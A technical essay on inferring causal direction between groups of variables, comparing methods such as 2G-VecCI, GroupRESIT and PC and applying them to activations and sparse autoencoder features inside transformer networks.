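Their procedure, GroupRESIT, handles any number of groups:

1. Train a neural network to predict each group from all the others, and measure how strongly its residuals depend on those other groups.
2. Place the group with the least dependent residuals last in the causal order, remove it, and repeat with the remaining groups.
3. Draw every arrow that the order allows, then prune the arrows with a regression that keeps or drops a whole group at a time.

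With two groups, the first two steps already give the direction. The third decides whether there is an arrow at all.

### PC on every variable

The most direct rival, which Wahl and colleagues call Vanilla-PC, needs no new theory. It runs the full PC algorithm on all the variables in both groups, counts the arrows from X to Y, subtracts those from Y to X, and divides the difference by the number of possible links between the groups. If the result is far enough from zero, the method identifies one group as the cause.

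Vanilla-PC also tests between groups, so it can find the direction in some graphs where the 2G-VecCI score is zero. But it has to infer far more structure than is needed to find the direction, and an early mistake can make many arrows wrong.

| Method | Linear effects, normal noise | Nonlinear effects | What reveals the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G-VecCI | yes | yes, with a suitable test | links gained or lost inside a group |
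| Trace method | yes | no | a map unrelated to its input's covariance |
| Group LiNGAM | no | no | independent residuals, if the noise is not normal |
| GroupRESIT | no | yes, if the noise is added at the end | independent residuals |
| Vanilla-PC | yes | yes, with a suitable test | arrows between single variables |

### Results on simulated data

For their linear simulations, Wahl and colleagues generated models of the form Y = AX + η_Y, with normal noise and random coefficients. They drew 100 random models for each setting and varied the settings widely:

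- from 50 to 500 samples;
- from 3 to 100 variables per group;
- from 1% to 90% of the possible links inside the groups;
- from 1% to 90% non-zero entries in A.

Both versions of 2G-VecCI used partial correlation tests. Wahl and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves instead of listing them. They report that the method does best when fewer than 10% of the possible links inside each group are present. Denser groups need more data, but with 500 samples the method was still reliable for groups of 100 variables with 30% of the possible links inside each group.

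The method does badly when fewer than 10% of the entries of A are non-zero, or when the effects are smaller than about 0.1. Both results fit the theory. If A is very sparse, few members of X share an effect in Y and few members of Y share a cause in X, so conditioning changes few links. If the effects are weak, conditioning still changes links, but the tests miss the changes.

With groups of 30 variables and 100 samples, the trace method and both versions of 2G-VecCI recovered the direction well, while Vanilla-PC did poorly when A was dense. Vanilla-PC was better when the groups were small and A was sparse. With groups of 100 variables and 500 samples, the trace method and 2G-VecCI.Full both did well. Wahl and colleagues judge their method, 2G-VecCI, to be better than the trace method when groups are large and interactions sparse, and about equal in other linear settings with plenty of data.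 The trace method is also much faster, so the case for 2G-VecCI on linear data is fairly modest.

Its clearer advantage is with nonlinear effects. Wahl and colleagues also simulated Y = AX² + η_Y, squaring each member of X. If X is normal with mean zero, its members are uncorrelated with their squares, so a linear regression of Y on X finds no effect that the trace method could use to infer direction. With a nonlinear independence test, 2G-VecCI.Full beat chance for groups of 15 and 25 variables, except when A was extremely sparse. The larger groups had 200 samples; for the smaller ones, the text gives 100 and a figure caption gives 200. Beating chance is a low bar, though, and Wahl and colleagues did not test 2G-VecCI.PC or a nonlinear rival, such as an additive-noise method, on these data.

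### What the simulations leave open

Simulations like these can show how many samples a method needs when its assumptions hold, and where it fails even then, but not how often those assumptions hold in real data. Wahl and colleagues built every linear model above with all the arrows between the groups running one way, no hidden variable affecting both groups, and independent samples.

The way they built them has two further consequences. The first concerns the links inside Y, which come from its noise terms and not from effects of one member of Y on another. Take

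$$Y_1 := X_1 + \eta_1, \qquad Y_2 := X_2 + \eta_2$$

where η₁ affects η₂ and X₁ and X₂ are independent. If Y₁ itself affected Y₂, a change in X₁ would normally reach Y₂ as well. Here it doesn't. No causal graph over the four variables is faithful to these data, so they fit the semi-causal model and not the one behind Theorems 1 and 2. This may be part of the reason that 2G-VecCI.Full did better than 2G-VecCI.PC, which Wahl and colleagues present as a surprise given that "the data is generated by a causal model".

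The second is that X and η_Y have similar densities in many of the settings, and Y then receives extra dependencies from X, so the effect group will often have more links than the cause group before any conditioning. A rule that named the denser group as the effect might do well on such data, although it has no justification in general. Wahl and colleagues didn't include this baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy requires the conditioning step.

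Each rival also tends to perform well on data generated by the model it assumes. Janzing and colleagues drew A and Σ_X independently, as the trace method assumes. When there was almost no noise, the method found the direction reliably with only five variables per group and ten samples. With ten variables per group and 1,000 samples, accuracy fell markedly as the noise grew. Much of that loss came from error in estimating the covariance matrices, since the method did far better when given the exact ones.

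Entner and Hoyer instead used non-normal noise, with five groups of 6 or 12 variables and between 200 and 1,000 samples. Their pairwise measure made the fewest mistakes about which group came first, and the residual test was close behind on the larger samples. The trace method did not improve with more data when the groups had only six variables, but Entner and Hoyer note that it was not designed for so few. With three groups of 100 variables, poor covariance estimates most affected the trace method and, on the smaller samples, the pairwise measure. They left violations of the model's assumptions to future work.

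Göbler and colleagues report that GroupRESIT outperformed several other algorithms on synthetic data. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Göbler (2025) showed results for 10 to 20 groups of 2 to 10 variables each, with 1,000 to 5,000 samples. The talk compared GroupRESIT with a version of the neural-network method GraN-DAG for groups and with a baseline called GRandReg. These experiments score the whole graph over many groups, so they don't measure accuracy on the two-group problem. Nobody in this literature appears to have run 2G-VecCI and GroupRESIT on the same pairs of groups.

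### Results on real data

Real data are a harder test, but they can only test the method if the true direction is known. Janzing and colleagues knew it because they created the effect themselves. They took 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits, blurred them or passed them through random filters, and used the trace method to infer which set was the original. The method was right in 94 of 100 cases, wrong in 2 and undecided in 4. The filters were linear and the researchers added only a little noise, so this is close to the best case for the method.

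Zscheischler and colleagues used climate "reanalysis" data, in which a climate model fills in quantities from observations, and chose four pairs of variables where physical reasoning suggests a direction. In each of 500 runs they drew 300 places on land and used 68 monthly values, so there were far fewer samples than variables. The table gives the share of runs in which the test rejected each direction at the 1% level.

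| Presumed cause → effect | Rejected this direction | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → soil moisture | 1% | 100% |
| Rainfall → humidity | 99% | 100% |
| Downward longwave radiation → air temperature | 7% | 100% |
| Downward solar radiation → upward longwave radiation | 87% | 100% |

The method never identified the wrong cause. It nearly always identified the right one for the first and third pairs, and it usually rejected both directions for the other two. Zscheischler and colleagues suggest that a hidden common cause explains this result for rainfall and humidity, and that feedback explains it for the two kinds of radiation.

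Another experiment compared daily water levels in 23 upstream and 23 downstream cities on the Rhine. The significance test mostly rejected both directions, perhaps because rain affects the whole river. Choosing the direction with Δ̂ closer to zero worked well with fewer than 22 samples, got worse at around 22, where the covariance estimates become unstable, and then improved again with more samples. But this rule drops the significance test, so it loses the test's protection against hidden common causes.

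Göbler and colleagues also tested GroupRESIT on real measurements from an assembly line. They knew only part of the causal order, so they could check only part of the result.

The real-data test of 2G-VecCI uses temperature records. El Niño and its opposite, La Niña, change sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific. Climate scientists have established that these changes affect temperatures in North America. Wahl and colleagues used surface temperatures from 1948 to 2021, with a region of the Pacific called ENSO 3.4 as X and British Columbia as Y. They removed the seasonal cycle and long-term trends, then averaged the Pacific temperatures over October to December and the British Columbia temperatures over January to March. This left one sample per winter, 73 in total.

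Each region is a grid of boxes, and using every box would have made the groups too large for so few samples. Wahl and colleagues therefore thinned the grids in different ways, such as keeping every second box in the Pacific and every third in British Columbia. They ran both algorithms on 41 of these *coarse-grainings* and set the threshold α to 0.01 for the verdicts.

| | 2G-VecCI.Full | 2G-VecCI.PC |
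|---|---|---|
| Score above zero (Pacific as cause) | 26 | 18 |
| Score below zero | 14 | 20 |
| Score exactly zero | 1 | 3 |
| Mean score | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.019 |

2G-VecCI.Full identified the Pacific as the cause in 59% of the coarse-grainings and British Columbia in 27%, and was inconclusive in the rest. Wahl and colleagues conclude that it finds the correct direction "with high probability". That seems too strong, because when the algorithm did infer a direction, it was wrong about three times in ten, and someone who had picked a single coarse-graining could not have known whether it was one that gave the wrong direction.

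The 41 results are also not independent, because they all come from the same 73 winters. Even if they were, fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

Group size may also have affected the results. To avoid a bias, Wahl and colleagues left out coarse-grainings in which the two groups differed by more than ten boxes. Such a bias can arise because each extra conditioning variable makes a dependence harder to detect, and tests on the smaller group have to condition on the larger one. The smaller group therefore tends to lose more links, which biases the score towards the larger group as the cause. The ten-box limit reduces this effect but may not remove it.

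2G-VecCI.PC, the version with the theoretical guarantee, was indecisive, with a mean score close to zero and slightly more negative scores than positive ones. Wahl and colleagues attribute this to unobserved common causes and dependence between successive years, which together make the effect too weak for the algorithm to detect.

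## What goes wrong when groups are large, averaged or numerous?

Large groups, such as the temperature grids in the El Niño example, require conditioning on many variables at once, which makes the tests less reliable. Researchers can instead replace each group with a shorter summary, but this can change the dependences that the method relies on.

### No test works for all data

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, when W is continuous, no test of whether U and V are independent given W works for all continuous data. If a test reports a false dependence at most 1% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also reports a true dependence at most 1% of the time, at any sample size. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 1% of the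 time.

The proof hides one variable inside another. It starts with data in which U and V are dependent given W, then rounds U to a few digits and writes those digits into W, starting at the twentieth decimal place. W barely changes, but it now determines U (apart from a little added noise), so V gives no further information about U, and the two are independent given W. Because the old and new data sets are almost identical, any test that detects the real dependence in the first will report a false one in the second.

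Tests without conditioning don't have this problem, because one can simulate independent data by shuffling the values of V. If W takes only a few values, one can run this test separately within each. If W is continuous, the user has to rule out some distributions in advance, for example by assuming that U and V depend on W smoothly enough for a regression to learn the relation.

This weakens the guarantee for 2G-VecCI, which assumes a test that becomes exact as the sample grows. Without further assumptions about the data, nobody can say how large the sample needs to be.

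### What each test assumes

*Partial correlation* assumes linear relations. Let Y₁ := X₁² + e₁ and Y₂ := X₁² + e₂, where X₁ and the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Y₁ and Y₂ have a correlation of 0.67, which conditioning on X₁ should remove. But a linear regression on X₁ removes none of it, so the link stays, as in the simulations with squared effects.

The test can also fail when the regression is exactly right. Shah and Peters give the example U := W·N₁ and V := W·N₂, where W, N₁ and N₂ are independent and normal. U and V are independent given W, but both tend to be far from zero when W is. The usual formula for the significance of a partial correlation doesn't account for this, so in large samples a test at the 1% level would falsely detect a dependence about 14% of the time.

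Their own test, the *generalised covariance measure*, corrects the formula. It regresses U on W and V on W by any suitable method, and multiplies the two residuals for each of the n samples to get R₁, …, Rₙ. The test statistic is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

which is approximately standard normal if U and V are conditionally independent and the regressions are good enough. The main requirement is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so each can be fairly slow to learn. The price is that the test detects only dependences that leave the residuals correlated on average.

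*Kernel tests* can detect dependences of almost any shape. They compare every pair of samples and check whether samples with similar values of U also have similar values of V, beyond what W accounts for. The running time of the standard versions grows with the cube of the sample size. They also work poorly when W has many dimensions, because nearly all the samples are then about equally far apart.

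To test groups against each other, Shah and Peters compute T for every pair of variables, one from each group, and take the largest absolute value. They then simulate how large that maximum would be by chance. This test works well when only a few pairs are dependent, and the theory allows groups that are large compared with the sample. But a pairwise test can miss a joint effect. For example, if V is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, V is independent of each coin alone but determined by the two together.

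### Large conditioning sets

In a partial correlation test, each variable in the conditioning set reduces the effective sample size by roughly one. Suppose there are 10,000 samples and two groups of 4,096 variables each, a common width for a language model's residual stream. When 2G-VecCI.Full tests a pair within a group, it first conditions on the group's other 4,094 variables, and an estimated partial correlation of 0.034 is significant at the 1% level. When it adds the other group, it conditions on 8,190 variables, and the estimate must reach 0.061 to be significant at the same level.

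A link with a true strength of 0.045 would therefore usually appear in the first graph and be missing from the second, even if conditioning did not change its strength. If one group has more of these borderline links, it will lose more of them, which shifts the score towards the conclusion that this group is the effect.

Random errors are less of a problem. A group of 4,096 variables has about 8.4 million pairs, so false links add about the same share to the density before and after conditioning, and they nearly cancel when the two densities are compared. But errors that conditioning makes more common don't cancel, however large the group is.

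### Features that are mostly zero

Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, which makes both kinds of error worse.

Suppose X contains a switch that is on for 1% of tokens, and two features in Y are active only when it is on, with unrelated strengths. Conditioning on X should remove the link between them. But all the variation left in the residuals comes from the same 1% of tokens, so the usual formula makes the partial correlation look ten times more precise than it is. With enough tokens, a test at the 1% level would keep the false link about 80% of the time. The generalised covariance measure avoids this error because it estimates the spread of the residuals' products directly.

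Suppose that two features are each active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength. In 10,000 tokens, we would expect them to be active together once if they were independent and never if they excluded each other, a difference too small for any test to detect reliably. A correlation test at the 1% significance level needs about 65,000 tokens to detect that they never occur together. This matters because colliders often create negative dependence, as in the earlier worked example.

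Many features are much rarer than this. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the average feature was active on less than one token in 110,000. At that rate, the same test would need about 85 billion tokens.

### Counting the tests

2G-VecCI.Full tests each pair of variables within each group twice, so groups of n and m variables require n(n − 1) + m(m − 1) tests. That is 19,800 tests for two groups of 100 variables and about 33.5 million for two groups of 4,096.

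With linear tests, even the larger number is manageable. Inverting the covariance matrix of both groups together gives every partial correlation that conditions on all the other variables, and inverting each group's own matrix gives the rest. Kernel tests have no such shortcut, so at one second each, 33.5 million of them would take more than a year.

2G-VecCI.PC has a worse problem, because it searches for separating sets. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, show that part of this cost is unavoidable. Their bound depends on s, the size of the largest set of variables that are all linked to one another by links that conditional independence cannot orient. Any method that recovers the graph from such tests alone, up to the arrows they cannot orient, needs at least

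$$2^s - s - 1$$

of them. Each subset of up to s − 2 of these variables might separate some pair in the set, and a method that leaves one subset out cannot exclude a graph in which it does. If all 30 variables in a group are directly linked, confirming this takes more than a billion tests.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of tests is exponential in s, whereas the number PC needs can be exponential in the largest number of links at any one variable, which is often much greater than s. They point out that if the causal order of the variables were known, one test per pair would be enough.

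### Averages and principal components

Researchers often avoid large groups by averaging each one. But suppose x affects two variables in opposite ways:

$$Y_1 := x + e_1, \qquad Y_2 := -x + e_2$$

The mean of Y₁ and Y₂ is (e₁ + e₂)/2, which doesn't depend on x. Wahl and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, where two types have opposite effects on heart disease and researchers studying the total have reached contradictory conclusions.

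Averaging can also create a dependence. In another of their examples, two variables share the causes W₁ and W₂:

$$Y := W_1 + 2W_2 + e_Y, \qquad Z := W_1 + 2W_2 + e_Z$$

Suppose Y = W₁ + 2W₂ + N₁ and Z = W₁ + 2W₂ + N₂, where the variables on the right are independent and each has variance 1. Y and Z are then independent given W₁ and W₂. Given only the mean of W₁ and W₂, Y and Z both still vary with W₂, and their partial correlation is 1/3. Conditioning on the weighted sum W₁ + 2W₂ would have preserved the independence, but finding those weights requires knowing how W₁ and W₂ affect Y and Z.

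Principal component analysis replaces a group of variables with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, ordered by how much of the group's variance each accounts for. Users often keep only the first. Suppose a group contains two unrelated variables, one with variance 99 and the other with variance 1. The first component accounts for 99% of the variance, but it misses the effect entirely if the cause affects only the variable with variance 1.

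2G-VecCI cannot use a single summary per group because it needs pairs of variables within each group. Keeping several principal components creates a different problem. Let Y₁ := x + e₁ and Y₂ := x + e₂, where x, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normal, with variances 1, 1 and 4.

| Pair | Size of correlation | Size of correlation given x |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ and Y₂ | 0.32 | 0 |
| The two principal components of Y | 0 | 0.38 |

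Conditioning on the cause removes a link within the effect group when we use the original variables, as it should, but adds one when we use the components. The added link violates principle P1 and counts as evidence for the wrong direction. The two components determine Y₁ and Y₂ exactly, so the error doesn't come from lost information. The method's result depends on which variables we choose to describe a group, and components that are uncorrelated by construction are a poor choice.

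### Treating each group as one variable

With three or more groups, one can also run PC treating each group as a single node. Ninad and colleagues call this the *vectorised* approach and compare it with two others. The *component-wise* approach extends Vanilla-PC to several groups and uses a majority vote to decide each arrow. The *aggregation* approach runs PC on one summary per group.

The simulations used linear systems with normal noise and were run 100 times per setting. The vectorised approach used the pairwise maximum test. Averaging did worse as positive and negative effects became more evenly balanced. The first principal component also did worse overall, especially when it had little weight in the causal effects. The component-wise approach found more links, but more of them were false, and it took much longer when the variables within each group were densely connected.

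These simulations favour the vectorised approach because they generate data from a causal model over whole groups and keep the groups fairly small. With large groups or few samples, the vector tests become unreliable, and some summarising of the groups is hard to avoid.

Ninad and colleagues therefore propose checking a summary against the full groups. They test the independences found among the summaries on the full groups, and the *independence score* is the share confirmed. The *dependence score* is the same share for dependences. Testing every dependence on the full groups would defeat the purpose of summarizing them, so in practice they test only the one with the strongest evidence for each link. The joint score is the average of the two scores.

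Their procedure, Adag (short for "adaptive aggregation"), uses a score to decide how much detail to keep:

1. Summarise each group by its first principal component.
2. Run causal discovery on the summaries and compute the chosen score.
3. If the score is below a target, add one more component to each group and repeat.

On simulated climate data with three groups of 49 grid points and 200 time steps, 85% of the links that Adag found were real, compared with 66% for the vectorised approach. Adag found 97% of the real links, and the vectorised approach found 98%. In other simulations, Adag did better on small samples but needed a higher target to match the vectorised approach when there was more data.

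The scores are a weak point because they come from tests on the full groups, which Adag is meant to avoid. A weak test tends to miss dependences, so almost any independence will appear to hold and a bad summary will look good. Adag also doesn't solve the two-group problem, because PC cannot orient a link between only two nodes. The climate simulation avoided this problem because causes came before their effects.

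### When a graph over groups can be trusted

Running 2G-VecCI on every pair of groups isn't a safe alternative, because a third group that affects both groups in a pair would act as a hidden common cause. Running PC over whole groups requires its own version of faithfulness, which Parviainen and Kaski (2017) call *groupwise faithfulness* in *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups*. This means that some acyclic graph over the groups must imply exactly the independences that hold between them.

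Faithfulness can fail for groups even if the individual variables are faithful to their own graph. Suppose group C contains two unconnected variables, and group A affects one while group B affects the other. Then A and B are independent, both unconditionally and given C. No graph over the three groups matches this pattern, because A and B should be dependent given C if C is a collider, and dependent without conditioning on C if it isn't.

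Parviainen and Kaski tested how common such failures are by generating random graphs of 20 variables and dividing the variables at random into groups of two to five. Failures were likely when the graphs were sparse and the groups small. They were less likely in dense graphs, but nearly every pair of groups in a dense graph is linked, so there is little structure to learn.

They also give an example in which PC draws a wrong arrow. It has four groups, with these arrows between single variables:

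d₁ → c₁ → a₁

a₂ → c₂ ← b₁

d₂ → c₃ → b₂

A and B are independent, and each is independent of D given C. The PC algorithm therefore makes C a collider, A → C ← B. It then orients the remaining link as C → D, since the opposite arrow would create new colliders. But the true arrows between C and D all run from D to C.

Parviainen and Kaski conclude that PC's later orientation rules cannot establish causation between groups. However, they prove that under groupwise faithfulness, a collider does imply that some variable in each outer group affects some variable in the middle group. In this example, a₂ and b₁ both affect c₂.

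However, the example is weaker than they suggest. They state that the four groups have exactly the independences of the graph that PC draws, but A and B are independent given D, while the graph implies that they should be dependent because D is downstream of the collider. PC misses this because it has already deleted the link between A and B and never tests them again. Adding variables couldn't repair the example. For D to make A and B dependent while C separates D from both, some variable in C would have to affect one in D, and the arrow from C to D would then be right.

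So the example shows that PC can go wrong when groupwise faithfulness fails, not that its rules fail when the assumption holds. Wahl and colleagues also reject the conclusion, because arrows run both ways between C and each of A and B. The true group graph therefore has cycles, but PC assumes there are none.

Parviainen and Kaski prove that if every group has at least two variables, even a correct arrow from one group to another never rules out an effect in the opposite direction. Other variables in the groups could form a causal chain in that direction without changing any independence between the groups.

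Wahl and colleagues give conditions under which groupwise faithfulness does hold. The single variables must satisfy the Markov property and faithfulness, and no cycle of single variables may extend beyond one group. Each middle group C must also be well enough connected inside:

- In A → C → B, every variable in C that A affects directly must have a directed path, inside C, to one that directly affects B. A variable that does both also counts.
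- In A ← C → B, every variable in C that directly affects A must share an ancestor inside C with one that directly affects B. The ancestor may be one of the two variables, or they may be the same variable.
- In A → C ← B, some variable in C must receive arrows from both A and B.

These conditions suit a brain region better than a set of features from one layer of a network. Features in the same layer don't affect one another, so the first condition holds only if every feature in C that A affects also affects B directly.

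If the conditions are in doubt, Wahl and colleagues suggest a cautious version called conservative PC. It checks the different sets that separate A from B, and marks the triple as ambiguous if some contain C and others don't. Given perfect tests and a group graph without cycles, its output is correct. It would flag the example with two unconnected variables in C, but it can miss failures that involve longer chains. Suppose the arrows are

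a → c₁ → d₁ and c₂ → d₂ → b

Every set of three neighbouring groups looks normal, and the group graph is the chain A → C → D → B. But A has no effect on B, and the algorithm's output would not show this.

Parviainen and Kaski simulated yes-or-no variables and found that learning the graph of single variables first was usually more accurate than treating each group as one variable. Ninad and colleagues found the opposite with continuous data. Treating groups as single variables probably did worse with yes-or-no data because each variable added to a group doubles the number of possible states, so most combinations are rare or missing from the sample.

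Parviainen and Kaski compared the graphs that two of their more accurate methods produced for the same nine groups of variables in real Boston house-price data. Turning one graph into the other took 19 changes, even though nine groups form only 36 pairs.

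## Which causal directions inside a neural network are already known?

A neural network is a program, so anyone with a copy can read all its equations. Before testing activations for causal direction, we should therefore check which directions its equations already determine. Wahl and colleagues had to infer the direction between the Pacific and British Columbia from temperature records because nobody can look up the equations that connect the two.

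### The computation graph is the causal graph

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how a neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model. The input corresponds to the noise terms because its value comes from outside the network. The activations and outputs are the variables that the equations compute, and replacing an activation is an ordinary intervention.

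As McGrath and colleagues point out, studying a neural network is almost the reverse of the usual situation in causal research. We know the causal model "with complete certainty", can read all the variables at once and can intervene as often as we like.

In a transformer, the equations lead to a simple rule about direction. Write $z_t^\ell$ for the residual stream at token position t after layer ℓ. Attention in layer ℓ computes

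$$a_t^\ell = \text{Attn}\left(z_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, z_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

so it uses only the previous layer, and only positions up to t. The MLP doesn't mix positions at all. It follows that

$$z_t^\ell \text{ can affect } z_{t'}^{\ell'} \text{ only if } \ell' > \ell \text{ and } t' \geq t$$

The condition on positions comes from *causal masking*, which prevents attention from using later tokens. Because of it, layer order alone doesn't determine whether one group can affect another. For example, a group at layer 3 on the fifth token can't affect a group at layer 9 on the second token, because the second token comes earlier. The layer 9 group can't affect the layer 3 group either, because layer 3 comes earlier, so there is no arrow in either direction. Anyone who records activations for a test of direction has to record token positions too.

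We can use the rule to work out which arrows are possible, but not how strong they are. The residual stream connects each layer to all the later ones, so most of the possible arrows exist. But many of the effects may be tiny, and they vary with the prompt.

### Two layers, or one

If X is at layer 3 and Y is at layer 9 on the same token, then X is upstream of Y, and no statistical test can make this more certain. If 2G-VecCI returned "Y is the cause of X", we would learn only that one of its assumptions or tests had failed. Methods that learn a graph from activations can take the layer order as given.

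If both groups are in the residual stream after the same layer, neither causes the other, because the network computes both from the layer below and no activation in a layer feeds into another in that layer. For example, if features for dangerous requests and features for apologies tend to be active together at layer 6, the dependence must come from earlier activations or from the prompts, where dangerous requests and apologies may occur together. "X is the cause of Y" and "Y is the cause of X" would both be wrong. 2G-VecCI has no output for "neither", and its closest output is "Causal direction cannot be determined".

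The parts of a layer can still have an order. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the MLP comes after attention, so the attention output can affect the MLP output of the same layer. Two groups in a layer have no order only if the network computes them at the same point.

### One concept at several layers

People who want to explain a model's behaviour are more likely to group features by meaning than by layer. Suppose that concept A appears at layers 3 and 9, and concept B at layer 6:

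1. Layer 3 computes A₃ and adds it to the residual stream.
2. Layer 6 uses A₃ to compute B₆.
3. Layer 9 uses B₆ to compute A₉.

The graph over single variables is a chain with no cycles:

A₃ → B₆ → A₉

Now put A₃ and A₉ into one group. The first arrow runs from group A to group B, and the second runs from group B back to group A:

A ⇄ B

Ferreira and Assaad (2025) explain in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs* that a cycle between groups can arise either from real feedback between variables in different groups or from the grouping alone. The cycle here comes from the grouping alone.

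In both cases, the arrows between the groups run both ways, which Wahl and colleagues rule out for the two-group method. To see what the method would do anyway, give B two features at layer 6, and let the noise terms stand for everything else that affects each feature:

$$B_1 := A_3 + e_1, \qquad B_2 := A_3 + e_2, \qquad A_9 := B_1 + B_2 + e_3$$

A₃ and the noise terms are independent and normal, with variance 1.

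| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃, A₉ | nothing | 0.76 | yes |
| A₃, A₉ | B | 0 | no |
| B₁, B₂ | nothing | 0.50 | yes |
| B₁, B₂ | A | −0.50 | yes |

Conditioning on B removes group A's only link, because A₃ affects A₉ only through B. Group B keeps its link. Conditioning on A₃, the common cause of B₁ and B₂, removes the dependence it creates between them, but conditioning on A₉, a collider, creates a new one. The score is −1 − 0 = −1, so the algorithm returns "B is the cause of A". This is only half right, because B affects A₉ but A₃ also affects B.

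The residual stream also carries A₃ directly to layer 9. If we add A₃ to the equation for A₉, then A₃ and A₉ stay dependent given B, so group A keeps its link and the score is zero. The method then gives no verdict, whereas without this arrow inside group A it gives a misleading one.

We can avoid the problem by splitting A into two groups, one for each layer. The order is then A₃, B, A₉, and we know it without any test. The group graph can't contain a cycle within a single pass if every group stays at one layer, or if the groups occupy separate blocks of layers. The drawback is that "Does A affect B?" becomes a different question at each layer.

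*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) allows groupings that produce cycles. It starts from a known group graph, which can contain cycles, and derives rules for working out the effects of interventions on whole groups. Each rule applies only if it is valid for every acyclic graph of single variables that would produce the same group graph. This is useful when only the group graph is available. For a neural network, it would mean ignoring most of what we know about the wiring.

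### When the output becomes the input

Later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single pass through the network. But most AI systems run many passes, and what one pass computes can become input to the next.

A language model chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so its later layers can affect its earlier layers through the text it generates. For example, the activations at layer 9 affect which token the model chooses, and that token affects the activations at layer 3 at the next position.

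**Latent reasoning.** Some models feed an internal state back without turning it into a word first. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop as

$$h_t = F(\text{prompt}, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the state that the model reaches at step t, and g turns it into the next input (or passes it on unchanged).

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time. *Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the basic equation as $h_{r+1} = F(h_r)$. In an example from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), two layers repeated eight times act as 16 "virtual" layers.

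An AI agent's action changes a file, a website or some other part of its environment, and the agent then takes in the result. This causal loop therefore runs partly outside the network.

If we draw one node per layer, each of these systems can have a cycle. The solution is to *unroll* the graph, which means drawing a separate node for each layer at each pass. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, did this for Ouro-2.6B, a language model that applies its 48 layers four times. They gave each use of a layer its own number:

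$$v = 48 \cdot \text{loop} + \text{layer}$$

The unrolled graph has 192 layers and no cycles. Counting from zero, layer 30 of the first loop is number 30 in this graph, and layer 10 of the second loop is number 58. Layer 30 is therefore upstream of layer 10 in the next loop, even though it is downstream of layer 10 within its own loop.

The unrolling has to happen when the data are recorded. Wang and Reid warn that when standard recording software is attached to a layer that runs several times, it keeps only the values from the last run and gives no error message. A test on such data would miss most of the computation.

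Unrolling works for the same reason in other time series. An effect can't precede its cause, so cycles remain only if the measurements are too coarse to separate the two, as Wahl and colleagues note. A network computes in discrete steps, and a complete log separates each step from the next. The exception is the part of an agent's loop that runs through its environment. A log with exact times shows that an action came before a change on a website, but not that the action caused the change, because the website's equations aren't in the network.

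Knowing how a loop is wired doesn't tell us how much it affects the model's answers. Aswal and colleagues used Coconut, a latent-reasoning method, to train two models with the same kind of loop, one on arithmetic problems and the other on following links through a graph. Removing the latent steps cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task.

### What can be recovered from a cycle?

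Sometimes unrolling isn't possible. Ferreira and Assaad give the example of poor mental health and drug use, which can worsen each other within days or even hours. A yearly survey of both would record only the combined result.

For systems with real feedback, researchers use a modified version of d-separation called *σ-separation* (sigma-separation). Two variables are in the same loop if each affects the other, directly or indirectly. Conditioning on a non-collider always blocks a path under d-separation, but under σ-separation it does so only if the path has an arrow from that variable to one outside its loop.

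The PC algorithm and its relative FCI ("Fast Causal Inference", which also allows hidden common causes) were designed for graphs without cycles. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, proved that both still give correct output when there are cycles, as long as we read that output slightly differently. The proof assumes that the data satisfy the Markov property and faithfulness with σ-separation in place of d-separation, and that the equations always have a unique solution. If the graph is sparse enough, the algorithms can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables, while an earlier method for the same setting could handle about five to seven.

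The algorithms can't determine directions inside a loop, because no conditioning set separates two of its members. Suppose C and D are independent causes of A, and A and B affect each other. PC will draw arrows from C and D to both A and B, and leave the link between A and B without arrowheads. The arrow from C to B is correct in that C affects B, but it doesn't show that the effect is direct.

This helps less when the cycle comes from the grouping. In the chain A₃ → B₆ → A₉, if C and D affect only A₃, then conditioning on group A makes C independent of B, because group A includes A₃. That independence would violate faithfulness if A and B formed a real loop, so PC draws C → A ← D and then A → B, and misses the effect of B on A₉. Wahl and colleagues prove that every σ-separation in the group graph corresponds to an independence in the data, but an independence in the data may not correspond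 to a σ-separation, as in this example. For a neural network, splitting the groups by layer is simpler and safer than looking for a cyclic graph.

### Features are readouts

So far, we have treated features as parts of the network, but a sparse autoencoder's features are not. The autoencoder calculates them from a layer's activations, and the network itself never uses the results. The graph is

feature ← activations → next layer

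No arrow leaves the feature, so changing its value has no effect on the output. To have an effect, we need to change the activations as well. With the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, setting feature i to a value v means replacing the activations x with

$$x' = x + \left(v - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

and running the rest of the network from there. "Feature A at layer 3 causes feature B at layer 6" is therefore shorthand. It means that if we write a different value of A back into layer 3, the activations at layer 6 change, and so does the value of B that we read from them.

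We read feature i with the vector $w_i$ but write it with a different vector, $d_i$, so if we write the value v and then read the feature again, we may not get v. The readings of other features at the same layer can also change if their reading vectors are not orthogonal to $d_i$. A researcher who writes to one feature may therefore change several, even though no feature in a layer causes another in the same layer.

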